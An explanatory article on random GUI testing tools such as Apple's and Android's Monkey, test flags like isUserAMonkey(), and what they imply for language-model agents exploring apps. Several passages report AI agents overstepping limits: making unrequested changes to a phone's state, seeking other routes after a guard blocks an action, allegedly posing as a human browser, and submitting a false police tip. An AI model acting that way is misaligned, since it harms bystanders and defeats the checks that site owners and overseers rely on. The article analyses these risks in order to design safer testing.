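# What automated app testing teaches about language-model agents that explore unfamiliar software

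## How programs explore apps, and what they can leave behind

A GUI testing tool looks for faults in an application by operating it through its graphical user interface (GUI), the screen of buttons, menus and text boxes that a person would use. It taps, types and swipes, and records any crash that follows. Programmers have tested software this way since about 1983, when Steve Capps's program the Monkey fed random clicks and key presses to early Macintosh software. The tools are inexpensive, can run continuously and will press any button, including Send, Delete and Call. Systems built on large language models now explore apps with the same buttons in a similar way, usually to learn how an app works rather than to break it.

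### How a tool picks its next event

A typical GUI testing tool runs in a loop. *Understanding Automated Web GUI Testing* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for websites. The tool inspects the current page, checks whether it has already seen an equivalent one, chooses an action, carries it out, and repeats the process on the resulting page. It stops when time runs out or when it finds nothing new to try. Testers call each input an event. Most events imitate a user's taps and key presses, but some tools can also send system events, such as the notice that a text message has arrived. The tools differ mainly in how they choose the next event.

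Monkey testing is GUI testing with random input. Google's Monkey, which comes with the Android developer kit, sends random types of events to random points on the screen and stops after the number of events the user has set. *Humanoid* (2019) notes that Monkey ignores the structure of the interface.

A model-based tool builds a map of the app as it explores. The map is called a UI transition graph, and its points are screens and its arrows are the actions that lead from one screen to another. The tool presses the untried buttons on the current screen, then navigates to another screen that still has some, and repeats this until none remain.

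A search-based tool treats testing as an optimisation problem. It generates many sequences of events and scores each one, for instance by coverage (the share of the app's code or screens that a run has reached). It then recombines and alters the best scorers to build the next batch. The weak point is the score, because a tap can change an app's state in ways too subtle for a scoring formula to capture, as *VLM-Fuzz* (2025) points out. Some newer tools instead use reinforcement learning. During the run, they become more likely to press buttons that have led to new screens and less likely to press buttons that repeatedly have not.

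More sophisticated testing tools have not always outperformed random ones. In *Automated Test Input Generation for Android*, Roy Choudhary, Gorla and Orso (2015) ran a set of Android tools on each of 68 apps for an hour, ten times. Monkey and a refined random tool called Dynodroid reached the highest average coverage, and Monkey triggered the most failures. The study is old, and Liu and colleagues left random tools out of their comparison, in which no family of tools won on every measure. But the 2015 result helps explain why programmers kept using Monkey, which takes no account of what it presses.

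### Why the tool has to press the button

Much of an app consists of event handlers, pieces of code that run only when a particular event occurs. Inspecting a Save button does not run the code behind it, and pressing the button once may not be enough to test that code. Arnatovich and Wang (2018), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Automated Techniques for Functional GUI Testing*, explain that a handler's result can depend on the app's internal state and on the exact order of earlier events, so a tester has to try sequences of events and not just each button once.

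The alternative to running an app is to analyse its code. Roy Choudhary and colleagues observe that Android apps make heavy use of deliberately scrambled code and of code that decides only at run time what to call next, both of which defeat almost every analysis tool. At the time, Google was already running each app on its cloud machines to look for malicious behaviour before listing the app in its store.

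Testing an app thoroughly can require giving a tool access that lets it affect people outside the test. In the 2015 comparison, every tool covered less than 5% of the code of K-9 Mail, an email client, because the app does very little without a working account. Giving a tool an account would fix this, but the tool could then reach the inbox, the compose window and the Send button, and email real people. Roy Choudhary and colleagues called for sandboxing to block such operations, and found that none of the tools considered it.

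A simulated app avoids the dilemma. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) imitates everyday apps in a web browser, where a bank transfer moves no money and a saved file restores the whole environment. These imitations are good for training and grading agents but poor for finding faults in the real apps, because they don't contain the real apps' code.

### Collateral damage and state pollution

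Testing or exploring an app can cause two distinct kinds of harm. Collateral damage is a lasting effect on people, data or systems outside the run. State pollution is a change left by one run that alters a later run's observations or actions.

A testing tool exploring a notes app causes collateral damage if it texts a note to a real contact, who will still have the message after the engineer wipes the test phone. The tool causes state pollution if it taps Delete All and leaves the app empty for the next run. Deleting dummy notes harms no one, but the next run never gets to edit an existing note, so it achieves lower coverage for a reason unrelated to the app's quality.

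*Reliable Testing* (Gyori, Shi and colleagues, 2015) uses "pollution" in this sense for ordinary automated tests that alter memory or files shared with other tests. Pollution also affects language-model agents. In *AndroidFlux* (2026), replaying an agent's recorded actions failed to reproduce 15 of 80 errors, and leftovers from earlier tasks were a primary cause.

One action can do both kinds of harm. If a tool posts a product review from a live shop account, customers read a fake review, and the shop may refuse another review from that account during the next run.

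Engineers have much better reasons to deal with pollution than with collateral damage. Pollution spoils their own results, so they notice it and fix it. Collateral damage affects someone else, and the test log may show only a successful tap.

### Where side effects land

Side effects can occur inside the app, on the device, on a remote server, or to another person. A reset returns an app or device to a known starting state, and whether it can help depends largely on where the side effect occurred.

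| Where it lands | Example | Does resetting the app undo it? | Does resetting the device undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the app | The tool deletes every note | Yes | Yes |
| On the device | The tool changes the system language | No | Yes |
| On a remote server | The tool places an order | No | No |
| On another person | A contact reads a text message | No | No |

"Yes" here means that the engineer saved a copy of the starting state. Clearing an app's data only empties the app, so it doesn't bring back the deleted notes. The thorough method on Android is to run the app in an emulator, a simulated phone inside an ordinary computer. Roy Choudhary and colleagues created a new emulator for every run and destroyed it afterwards, so no changes inside the app or on the device carried over to the next run.

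The table also depends on the notes being stored only on the phone. If the app copies them to a company's server, they are deleted there too, and after the wipe the app signs in again and downloads an empty list. Wu and colleagues treat this as a basic obstacle to experiments on everyday apps, whose state is spread across the app's own storage, caches and remote services. Some researchers avoid such apps. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions*, dropped the Instagram and Walmart tasks from one of their benchmarks because remote servers control those apps.

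Wiping a phone does not undo changes on a server, but other methods may. *Planarian* (2026) describes a rollback for agents that restores the affected state of remote services along with local files and processes, even when the service offers no checkpoints. Keeping parallel attempts from interfering with one another on the server is harder, and requires the service to support separate branches.

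An undo button may not reverse all the effects of an action. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) held workshops with 12 specialists to classify the consequences of actions in mobile apps, and the group concluded that reversibility was far more complicated than the researchers had assumed in their first draft. Some messaging apps let the sender retract a message only within a short window, perhaps two minutes. An order is harder to cancel after it has shipped than just after it is placed. Even a successful reversal may leave confirmation emails behind, and it can't make another person forget sensitive information they have already seen.

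Their classification also includes changes to physical objects, such as a smart light that an app turns on. These changes don't fit neatly into any of the four places, but for a reset they belong with changes on the remote server, since wiping the phone does not turn off the light.

### What changes when the explorer is a language model

An exploration agent is a language-model system that operates an application to learn how it works, before or apart from a user's task. The idea comes fairly directly from testing. *Not All Graphs Are Maps* (Orsini, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues, 2026) names the testing tool DroidBot as an important predecessor of agents that explore apps, including AppAgent. *UI-KOBE* (2026) describes AppAgent as building a store of knowledge about an app from exploration and demonstrations.

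TAG-Nav explores an app much as an older testing tool does, using fixed rules and chance to pick actions. It takes up to 1,000 walks through the app, each at most five steps forward from the opening screen. On most walks it tries an untested action, attempts to return, checks that it is back on the previous screen, and tries another. A language model that can also read images then turns the resulting map into short records of what each screen is for and how to reach it.

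The check for a successful return compares screens, so it can miss changes that the screen doesn't show. For example, a message stays sent after the explorer has gone back to the inbox. Orsini and colleagues used dedicated test devices with disposable accounts, which limits the harm a stray tap can do to the account's owner but gives less protection to anyone who receives the message.

Where the language model also picks the actions, four differences from the older tools matter.

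Monkey is as likely to press Delete Account as Next if the two buttons are the same size. A language-model agent reads the labels, so it can avoid the dangerous button or look for it. Judging an action's consequences is harder than reading its label. Zhang and colleagues found that the models of 2024 had only a moderate grasp of what an action would affect, and tended to overestimate its impact. Models have improved enormously since, but an agent still can't tell from the word Continue alone whether a button will place an order.

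The agent also writes plausible text. Random characters rarely get past a form that asks for an email address, a date and a postcode. Language models fill in such forms properly, and Liu and colleagues explain that testers find them particularly useful here because a valid form opens up deeper screens. But this is a problem for whoever receives the form, since a well-written false message is harder to spot and throw away than junk.

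Agents can also pursue aims, which lets them carry out long sequences of taps that a random tester would rarely complete. Suppose that every screen has 20 buttons and that a random tester starts each attempt from the opening screen. On average, it will complete a particular two-tap sequence once in 400 attempts and a particular five-tap sequence once in 3.2 million. At five taps a second, the rate Roy Choudhary and colleagues set for Monkey, that is about 22 times an hour for the two-tap sequence and about once in 37 days for the five-tap one. So random testers mostly cause accidents that take only a tap or two, whereas an agent trying to learn how ordering works can go straight through basket, address and payment.

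Agents that are good at completing tasks can still make changes the tasks did not call for. Wu and colleagues counted these changes by comparing the complete state of their simulated phone before and after each task. The nine agents they tested made such changes in 4.7% to 14.5% of attempts, and more capable agents did not always have lower rates. These agents had definite tasks, but an exploration agent presses buttons to find out what they do. Its unneeded changes are harder to define because there is no expected outcome to compare against.

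Finally, an exploration agent keeps notes between runs. In *Coati* (2026), notes from a first visit cut a route through an unfamiliar app from a median of 18.5 steps to 6 or 7. In *Beyond Static GUI Agent*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language-model testers a memory of earlier sessions, including which actions had caused crashes, and the testers found 57% to 198% more bugs. The memory works partly by steering later runs towards the trouble spots. This helps a tester investigate crashes, but it is a problem if the trouble spot is a button that contacts strangers.

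Such notes are technically state pollution, since one run leaves something behind that changes the next, but here that is their purpose. The notes are stored outside the app, so resetting the phone does not erase them, and they may still describe changes to the app that the reset has undone. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) starts from the premise that stored knowledge is unreliable, and trains an agent to decide before each action whether to follow a stored hint fully, partly or not at all.

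## The Macintosh Monkey and the 911 call: telling software that no person is at the controls

A test flag is a signal that an application can check to find out whether a program, rather than a person, is operating it. If the flag is on, the application can skip actions that its developer doesn't want a testing tool to trigger. Apple's programmers introduced such a flag in 1983 to make their tests run for longer, not to protect anyone.

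### The Monkey that kept quitting

The first Macintosh had 128K of memory, which left about 90K for applications. Hertzfeld recalls in *Monkey Lives* that the drawing program MacPaint used about 66K of this for three off-screen buffers, each the size of the whole screen. By autumn 1983 MacPaint and the word processor MacWrite had nearly all their features, but MacPaint was always close to running out of memory, and the programmers struggled to reproduce the sequences of actions that crashed it.

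Steve Capps was working on a way for the Macintosh to demonstrate itself by replaying recorded input. He realised that the same mechanism could feed random input to an application, and wrote the Monkey. At first it clicked and dragged at random positions. Capps then refined it so that set percentages of its events were menu commands, window drags and so on. This probably made the Monkey quit the application more often, because Quit is a menu command.

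The programmers thought running the Monkey all night would be a good test of an application. But a run usually ended within 20 minutes, even if the application didn't crash, because the Monkey chose Quit. If it was equally likely to choose Quit at any moment, and runs lasted 20 minutes on average, only about one run in 26 billion would have lasted eight hours.

Bill Atkinson came up with a system flag called MonkeyLives, which was on whenever the Monkey was running. The team stored it at memory address 256, a newly freed slot at the start of the area for system-wide values. MacPaint and other applications could check the flag and, while it was on, disable Quit and anything else the programmers wanted the Monkey to avoid. After that, the Monkey could run all night or longer.

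MonkeyLives began as a way to get more testing done, not to prevent collateral damage, since a stray Quit only wasted testing time. But a programmer can disable a dangerous command the same way as an inconvenient one, and Android's engineers later had a much better reason to do so.

### A voice in the device lab

*Androids* (Haase, 2022), a history of the team that built Google's phone operating system, describes a lab full of phones running monkey tests. The Hacker News commenter lawgimenez quotes the passage. Over the years, an engineer called Bruce expanded the lab from seven devices to more than 400. One day he walked in and heard a voice say "911-What's your emergency?" because a phone under test had called the American emergency services.

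In response, his colleague Dianne Hackborn added a function called isUserAMonkey() to Android. An app can call this function before doing something that a random tester shouldn't do. Haase gives dialling the phone and resetting the device as examples.

The call is less surprising given how many taps a lab produces. Suppose that a dialling screen has 16 equally likely buttons, and that the tester starts each attempt with an empty number. It will press 9, 1, 1 and Call in that order once in 65,536 attempts on average. At five taps a second, that takes one phone about 15 hours and 400 phones about two minutes. A real lab would need longer, because Monkey spends most of its time on other screens. But Monkey can also press system keys, and Android's guide to the tool lists Start Call among them.

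No reset can undo such a call, so the safeguard has to work before the phone dials.

### Setting the flag and checking it

The testing tool turns the flag on before it starts, and the app checks the flag just before the dangerous step:

```
# In the testing tool
user_is_monkey = true
start_random_taps()

# In the phone app, after a press on Call
if user_is_monkey:
    return            # skip the call
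dial(number)
```

The app relies entirely on the tool to set the flag and doesn't use the pattern of taps to determine whether a person is there.

A real example is the factory reset, which erases a phone. Its code is in *MasterClearConfirm.java*, part of the settings app in Replicant, a free-software version of Android. The user has to get through a general warning, then an unlock pattern if the phone has one, and then a final warning that this will erase everything. The function that runs after the last confirmation begins with the monkey check, and if a monkey is running, it returns without erasing anything. It makes sense to put the check after all the warnings, because they are meant to make people stop and think and don't have that effect on a program that presses buttons at random.

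Momtaz's *Allow for setting test type as a monkey* made the flag available to other testing tools by adding setRunAsMonkey() to UiAutomation, an interface through which test programs operate Android apps. According to Android's documentation, apps can then avoid "potentially undesirable actions such as calling 911 or posting on public forums".

On this interface the flag is off by default. That is reasonable for a scripted test, since a script that tests the Call button needs the button to work. Google's *Allow for declaring a test as a monkey type test* distinguishes monkey tests from functional tests, and treats a test as functional unless its author specifies otherwise. This is a bad default for a tool that explores an app through the same interface, because the tool's author has to know about the flag and remember to turn it on.

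Momtaz's code also lets the test continue, after logging an error, if its request to the operating system to set the flag fails. This is probably rare, but a more cautious design would refuse to start the run.

### One guard at a time

Turning on the flag protects nothing by itself. In Google's wording, applications "may choose" not to perform harmful actions when the flag is on, so someone has to find each dangerous action in each app and put a check in front of it.

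Android's own code needed three separate checks to stop monkeys from changing whether a phone synchronises its accounts. Zhu's *Prevent sync state changes when user is a monkey* added one to the menu of the data usage screen, one to the global switch in the account settings, and one to the checkbox for each individual account. If Zhu had missed any of them, a monkey could still have changed the setting and left the phone in a different state for the next run.

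Zhu did the same for the flashlight button in *disable flashlight for monkey tests*. In *Don't let monkeys launch storage management activities*, Yamasani guarded two places where the settings app opens another app's screen.

Several of these changes cite a bug number, which suggests that engineers often added a guard after a monkey had already caused trouble. That approach is fine for a flashlight, but it is worse for phone calls, public posts and payments, because the accident that prompts the guard affects real people.

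The guards in these examples are also in Android's own settings and system screens, where the people running the monkeys can get the code changed. The same was true at Apple, where one small team worked on both the Monkey and the applications it tested. But the developer of an outside app may never have heard of isUserAMonkey(), and may not learn that someone's testing tool has been posting nonsense until the nonsense appears.

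Engineers can sometimes fix the tool or the test instead. Brown (2011), in *Prevent monkey from turning off the screen*, changed Monkey's random event generator. Muramatsu (2012), in *Prevent monkey tests from toggling airplane mode*, made the test full-screen and deactivated some events because a monkey kept reaching the airplane mode switch through the quick settings panel. These fixes don't require the app developer's cooperation, but they only work if the tester can specify in advance which inputs cause trouble, and Monkey doesn't distinguish a Send button from any other part of the screen.

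### The code behind the guard

A check that stops a monkey from dialling also stops it from finding faults in the code that dials. How much code goes untested depends on where the developer puts the check. In the factory reset, a monkey can still go through the warnings and find a crash in any of them, and only the erasure never runs. In the data usage menu, Zhu put the check before the confirmation window opens, so a monkey never reaches that window and would miss any fault in it.

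So the check should come immediately before the step that can't be undone. A developer can then test that step separately by replacing the real phone line with a stand-in that records the number without calling anyone. This takes more effort than adding one line of code. It takes even more for an action on a remote server, because the stand-in has to imitate the server's replies.

Some guards change what the tester sees as well as what it can do. Zhu's *Prevent monkey from changing adoptable storage settings* made the settings app treat a monkey as a user without permission to change how the phone uses a storage card. The monkey then tests the screen a restricted user would see, and the administrator's version gets no random testing.

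Developers can also use a test flag to give a testing tool more access. *Is your user a goat?* (2015) recommends isUserAMonkey() for screens, such as a login, that a monkey would have no chance of getting past. Chabot, in *Add ActivityManager#isRunningInTestHarness() public API*, shows a related flag that loosens a security check. Android normally refuses a program that lacks permission to use an account's credentials, but with the test flag on, it logs the missing permission and lets the program through.

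This helps coverage, but it also gives attackers a reason to forge the flag. An attacker gains nothing by posing as a monkey if the flag only disables the Call button, but if it also opens accounts, the system has to control who can set it. In Wang's *Rename ro.monkey to monkey.running*, the same loosened check also requires a debuggable version of Android, which keeps it off ordinary phones. Google's later Test Harness Mode has its own flag, and Android's *Implement Test Harness Mode* advises manufacturers to change as little as possible in response to it.

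### Rewriting the app for the monkey

Developers add these checks by hand, so an obvious improvement would be to add them automatically. *Making Android apps monkey-friendly* (Paydar, 2020) proposes something close to this. Earlier work tried to improve the monkey, but Paydar suggests leaving it unchanged and having a program restructure the app under test so that random input works better on it. The paper briefly describes the idea and gives two sample scenarios. Its goal is to make testing more effective rather than to prevent harm.

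A program that can rewrite an app before a test could also look for every place where the app dials a number or sends a text message, and insert a check before each one. Developers would then not have to remember to add the checks themselves, and the version released to customers would not need them.

This would work best for actions that go through a recognisable system function, as phone calls do. It would work much less well for actions on a server, because an app may submit a review, place an order and load a picture through the same networking code, and a rewriting tool can't easily distinguish the requests that affect other people. Testing would also be less accurate, since the tester would be running a modified copy of the app. The developer would waste time on faults that the rewriting introduced and miss any that it happened to remove, which would then reach customers.

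### Apps that behave differently under test

So far the app's developer has been on the tester's side. But some testers run apps because they don't trust the developer. For them a test flag is a liability, because a malicious app that can detect a test can hide its harmful behavior until the test is over.

Ruggia, Nisi and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking the Veiled*, measured how often Android apps react to signs of analysis. They ran 20,556 malicious apps and 21,154 benign ones twice each in an emulator, once with the emulator disguised as a real phone and once without the disguise. The disguise worked by giving an app false answers when it looked for telltale files, device names or sensors. They report that 14% of the malicious apps and 4% of the benign ones refrained from running in the undisguised emulator, though elsewhere they give the 14% as a share of evasive malware only. Evasive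 malware was also more likely to use sensitive functions, such as recording audio and video, when the emulator was disguised.

The experiment was about emulators and other signs of analysis, and it doesn't establish that malware uses isUserAMonkey(). But these apps work to find indirect clues, and calling an official function that returns "true" during a test would be easier. Benign apps can also have honest reasons for such checks, such as protecting bank credentials from tampering.

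A tester who suspects the app should therefore leave the flag off and protect bystanders another way, such as by using a phone with no connection to the telephone network. If the tester trusts the developer, the flag should be on. The same tool can do both kinds of testing, but only in separate runs.

### When the explorer is a language model

Most of the mechanism works unchanged for language-model agents. The check is in the app, so the same line of code stops a press on Call whether the explorer chose the button randomly or deliberately. This is an advantage over relying on the explorer to be clumsy or to have good judgement.

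The agent's developer still has to turn the flag on. It is off by default for an agent that works through UiAutomation, and an agent that sends its taps another way, such as through Android's ordinary debugging commands, may never set it.

But silent guards can mislead an agent that is exploring an app to learn how it works. When Zhu's flashlight button ignores a tap, a random tester is unaffected because it wasn't trying to learn what the button does. An exploration agent may record that the button is broken, or that turning on the flashlight takes another step. A later run on a real user's phone, with the flag off, may rely on that note. A simple fix is for the app to display a message saying that it blocked a real action during a test and what the action would have been. Unlike Monkey, a language model can read the message and learn what the button does without the action being carried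 out.

When a button is blocked, an agent may also look for another way to do the same thing. After failing to switch off synchronisation in one menu, it could try the account settings, and then the checkbox for each account. A random tester finds an unguarded route only by chance. Gaps in the guards therefore matter more with a capable agent, and adding each guard after an accident looks like a weaker approach.

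The flag also works poorly on a phone that a person is using. In Momtaz's code, the command that sets the flag doesn't name an app, so the flag applies to the whole device. Testers want this in a lab, but on a personal phone where an agent is exploring an app in the background, a phone app that checks the flag could block the owner's call for an ambulance. If an agent and the phone's owner share the device, each tap would need its own flag so that the phone app could block the agent's press on Call and accept the owner's.

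### Identifying agents on the web

Browsers already have a flag like MonkeyLives. When another program controls a browser through WebDriver, a web standard for automation, the browser sets a property called navigator.webdriver to true, and any web page can read it. According to the standard, pages can use this property to run different code during automation, much as MacPaint disabled Quit. In practice, websites mostly use it as one of several clues for detecting bots, and people who run bots often switch it off.

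Signed requests are harder to fake because a valid signature requires a private key, which the agent's operator keeps. The agent's software signs each request with that key, and the website checks the signature against a matching public key that the operator publishes. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025, and Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, supports the method. An unsigned request may still come from either a person or an agent whose operator chose not to sign.

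A signature identifies an operator but doesn't show whether a person wants the result of a tap. When isUserAMonkey() returns "true", the app can assume that no person does, although the flag doesn't identify anyone. A shop needs this information because an agent can send the same order, with the same valid signature, either to buy shoes for a customer or to find out how the checkout works. The shop should send the shoes only in the first case.

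Operators of exploration agents would therefore need to send a separate marker meaning "this is practice". A shop that honoured the marker could check the form as usual, show a sample confirmation page and charge no one. But the shop would have to build a practice version of every form that matters, and guard against people who use it to probe the site for weaknesses. Many shops would find it easier to block any visitor that sends the marker.

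Many already treat automation that way. Talsec's *Automation detection* describes a feature of the company's security toolkit that lets an Android app detect when the testing framework Appium or UI Automator is controlling it. The company presents such control as a possible attack, for example by a bot farm. Hackborn added isUserAMonkey() so that apps could protect bystanders from a test, but some developers have used it to detect and block bots.

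An operator has a good reason not to identify its agent, because an identified agent may be blocked while a competitor's unmarked agent gets in. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser posed as an ordinary person's browser. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a user should have the same access as the user. That argument is much weaker for exploration than for a purchase a customer has requested, because exploration may not serve any customer, and only the operator may benefit from what the agent learns.

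An operator might also withhold the signal to learn how the real site behaves, since a practice checkout may leave out the address errors and payment failures that the agent will encounter later. Guarded code creates the same problem in app testing. Wanting realistic results is a fair reason to ask the site's owner for permission to test with a real account, but it doesn't justify sending unmarked orders to a stranger.

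Even an accurate signal that no person is at the controls has no effect on a site that doesn't check for it. In July 2026, an agent submitted a false murder tip to a police site. The site could have set the tip aside automatically only if the agent had sent a practice marker and the site's developers had already written code to recognise it. The owner of a public form has little reason to write that code before the first bad submission arrives.

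## Android Monkey: limiting which apps and inputs a random tester can reach

A test flag only helps if the app checks it, but Google's Monkey also has options that work on any app, which the tester sets when starting a run. They control which apps Monkey may open, what kinds of input it sends and how fast, and when it stops. Testers mostly use these options to find more faults, but some of the options also prevent unintended damage.

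### Which apps Monkey may open

A typical command in the manual from Android Developers looks like this:

```
adb shell monkey -p your.package.name -v 500
```

The command opens one app and sends 500 events. The -p option restricts Monkey to the apps the tester lists, each identified by its Android package name. The tester can allow more apps by repeating the option. Monkey blocks any attempt to open a screen in another package.

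Without -p, Monkey can enter any app on the device. This is a bad default for a phone with someone's email and messaging accounts on it, because the shortest command gives the widest access. Monkey would be safer if it required the tester to name at least one app. Android's own script for long runs (Unplugged hosts a copy) fills in a list of apps when the tester gives none, but that list includes Google's contacts app, a poor choice for a phone that holds real people's numbers.

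Some apps can't be tested alone. The Android Developers site gives the example of an app that asks the user to select a contact, which requires the tester to allow a second package. Each added package lets Monkey test more features but also increases the damage it can do.

The -c option restricts Monkey to screens in certain categories, which are labels that developers attach to them. By default, Monkey selects screens with either the launcher label, which marks an app's entry in the phone's menu, or a label meant for Monkey. This default does little to limit harm because nearly every app has a launcher screen.

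When a run ends normally, Monkey doesn't close the apps it opened. The device stays in the state the last event left it in, perhaps with a half-written message on the screen, and the next run starts from there unless the tester resets the device.

### How Monkey picks an input

The tester can also change the mix of inputs. In Mobile Utopia's *MonkeySourceRandom.java*, a copy of Monkey's code from Android 1.5, Monkey draws a random number to choose a group of inputs, then picks an input at random within that group. Most draws produce more than one event, because Monkey counts a key's press, its release, and every small movement of a drag as separate events.

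| Group | Default share of draws | Average events per draw |
|---|---|---|
| Taps | 15% | 2 |
| Drags | 10% | 6.5 |
| Trackball movements | 15% | 10.2 |
| Direction keys | 25% | 2 |
| Menu and similar keys | 15% | 2 |
| System keys | 2% | 2 |
| App launches | 2% | 1 |
| Opening or closing a keyboard | 1% | 1 |
| Any key at all | 15% | 2 |

A draw produces about 3.65 events on average across all groups, so a run of 500 events contains about 137 draws. About 20 of those draws are taps and about three are system keys. A tester who reads "2%" as a share of the 500 events would expect ten system keys.

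### The chance of a Call press

Call is one of Monkey's system keys. Before a change recorded in the Android Open Source Project's *Monkey updates for new keyboard features*, there were seven: Home, Back, Call, End Call, Volume Up, Volume Down and Mute. If system keys make up 2% of events, the phone has all seven, and Monkey is equally likely to pick each, the chance that a given event presses Call is 2% divided by 7, or 1 in 350.

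If all 500 events were separate draws, the chance of at least one Call press would be 1 − (349/350)^500, or about 76%. With 137 draws it is 1 − (349/350)^137, or about 32%.

That still leaves out the last group in the table, which can produce any key the system defines, including Call. If there are 100 such keys, the group adds another 0.15 percentage points to the chance on each draw, which raises the chance for the whole run to about 45%.

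Setting the share of system keys to zero with --pct-syskeys 0 does not rule out Call presses, because the any-key group also includes Call. Monkey scales up the other groups until they total 100%, so the any-key group grows from 15% to 15.3%.

| Settings for a run of 500 events | Chance of at least one Call press |
|---|---|
| Defaults | 45% |
| System keys at zero | 19% |
| System keys and "any key" both at zero | 0% |

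The same update added Volume Mute to the list of keys, which made eight. In January 2011 Brown tried to exclude End Call and the power button, but the code seems to contain a mistake. It uses Java's "continue" statement, which jumps to the test at the end of the loop, and that test checks only whether the phone has the key, so Monkey would still press the power button on a phone that has one. A tester should therefore check the log for forbidden inputs and not just trust the setting.

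The same test makes Monkey pick again when the phone lacks the chosen key. Phones with no Call key, probably including most sold today, therefore never get a Call press. Some devices have no system keys at all. For these, *android/system/monkey* (balsini) proposes setting the share of system-key events to zero, because otherwise Monkey fails with an error when it finds no key to send.

According to Microsoft's *Intent.ActionCallButton Field*, pressing Call takes the user to the dialler or another screen for placing a call. It doesn't dial a number by itself. In the code of AICP, a community-built version of Android, holding the key down opens the voice dialler instead. The percentages above are therefore the chances that Monkey tries to open the dialler, and the chance that it reaches a person is much lower.

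If the dialler isn't on the allowlist, Monkey should block it from opening. With no allowlist, the dialler opens, later taps may land on the number keys, and another press on Call may dial whatever they entered. The allowlist also protects better than key settings do, because Monkey can open the dialler by tapping its icon, which no key setting prevents.

### Speed, length and repetition

By default, Monkey sends events as fast as it can. Patel, Srinivasan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Random Testing for Android*, ran it at full speed on 15 popular apps, including Facebook, WhatsApp and Skype. Monkey crashed all of them, after an average of 7,513 events and 85 seconds. That is about 88 events a second, too fast for a person watching the screen to step in.

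The throttle option adds a fixed delay between events. With a delay of half a second, Monkey sends two events a second, which gives an engineer some chance to stop a run that has gone wrong and puts less load on the servers behind the app. But a rate limit doesn't make any single event safer, and it gives little protection over a long run, since 18 hours of testing at that rate still comes to about 130,000 events.

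The event count sets the maximum length of a run, but crashes usually end it sooner. By default, Monkey stops when the app crashes, stops responding or hits a permission error. In tests by Patel and colleagues, Instagram lasted 279 events and the New York Times app 24,358. To run Monkey all night, a tester can set it to ignore these errors, but this gives it much more time to take unwanted actions.

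A seed is a number that fixes the random sequence. Two runs with the same seed send the same events in the same order, so an engineer can replay a run to find which tap caused a crash. The results can still differ. If a new message has pushed the others down in an inbox, the same tap opens a different email. Patel and colleagues therefore reused the seed on a fresh emulator.

Replaying a run is a bad way to investigate collateral damage. If the first run texted a stranger, a faithful replay on the same account will text them again. The engineer should disconnect the phone or use a stand-in for the server before replaying it.

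### Getting out of the allowed app

The -p allowlist doesn't fully confine Monkey, because Monkey can leave an app without launching another one. On most Android phones, dragging down from the top of the screen in almost any app opens a system panel with notifications and switches for Wi-Fi and airplane mode. Armed Pineapple, a software blog, calls -p "an absolute must" but warns that system buttons and certain gestures still take Monkey to other parts of Android.

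Testers have repeatedly tried to prevent Monkey from changing device settings. In *how to prevent entering settings when using monkey test*, a user called pop describes running 2,000 events on an LG G4 with only one app allowed. Monkey still sometimes got into the settings and changed them. In *how to prevent from android monkey to turn off wifi*, sdet_liang reports that Monkey sometimes turned off the Wi-Fi even with taps set to 90% of events and drags to 10%.

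The second case rules out the keys, because the two shares add up to 100% and leave nothing for any other group. Going by the counts in the table above, a run of 5,000 events would include roughly 200 drags. Monkey most likely opened the panel with one of them and then tapped the Wi-Fi switch.

The remedies vary in how well they fit the problem:

- **Blocking the Settings app.** One reply to pop suggests giving Monkey a blocklist, a file of packages it may not enter. This keeps it out of the Settings app but not out of the pull-down panel, which is separate. The suggested command also leaves out -p, so Monkey could enter every app that isn't on the blocklist.
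- **Sending fewer risky inputs.** Armed Pineapple recommends reducing or disabling drags, menu keys, app launches and the any-key group. Without drags, Monkey can't pull down the panel, but it also can't test scrolling.
- **Covering or locking the screen.** Muramatsu's full-screen fix for the airplane mode switch is one example. Android 5.0 and later can also pin an app, which keeps it in front and blocks access to the status bar. This seems the best of the remedies, since Monkey can still drag inside the app.
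- **Repairing the setting.** FunTester, in *Programmatically Controlling WiFi for Stable Android Monkey Testing*, describes a helper app that checks the Wi-Fi every minute during unattended runs.

The last remedy, turning the Wi-Fi back on, helps the tests but could harm other people. When Monkey disconnects the phone by chance, it also prevents the app from posting, ordering or sending anything over the internet. Reconnecting makes sense only if the tester has already made sure that the app can't do harm online.

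### What people do that Monkey doesn't

A large loss of coverage would be a good reason not to limit Monkey. Patel and colleagues tested how its mix of inputs affects coverage by raising one group of inputs at a time to 75% and shrinking the rest in proportion. Average line coverage fell from 36.7% to between 32.0% and 35.5%. Raising taps to 75% cut the share of system keys from 2% to about 0.6% and lowered coverage by only 1.2 percentage points. They didn't test removing system keys entirely, but this would probably reduce coverage only slightly in most apps.

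Slowing Monkey down didn't hurt coverage either. Delays of 0, 100, 200 and 600 milliseconds between events made no significant difference. Slower runs use more machine time, which matters to a company testing thousands of builds, but they don't miss more faults.

*An Empirical Comparison between Monkey Testing and Human Testing (WIP Paper)* (Mohammed, Cai and Meng, 2019) compared Monkey with eight students testing Amazon, Candy Crush, Spotify, Twitter and Viber. Monkey ran on the apps for between 15 and 60 minutes, and each student tested them for two hours in total. The researchers logged events inside each app, such as a button click or a change in the phone's network status.

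Monkey and the students produced about the same number of different events, but the mix was different. Clicks and other uses of the interface made up 0.1% to 14.7% of Monkey's events, depending on the app, and 5.4% to 61.6% of the students'. Monkey produced more system events, and the researchers often saw it open the panel of settings shortcuts and change settings there. The study was small, but it suggests that the escapes testers complained about are a normal part of Monkey's behavior.

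Monkey did worst on Candy Crush and Spotify, where the user has to press certain buttons in order. It came closest to people on Viber, an app for calls and messages. Almost every point on Viber's contacts screen is a button, and the buttons work in any order, so a random tap usually does something. This makes the app easy for Monkey to test, but it also means a random tap can easily contact someone. Mohammed and colleagues counted events, not calls, so their results don't show whether any calls went through.

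### One allowed app can reach many people

An allowlist may do little to protect people outside the test when one app has many functions. In WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, users can also pay, shop, order taxis and open other companies' small apps. These functions all belong to one package, so Monkey's -p option can only allow all of them or none.

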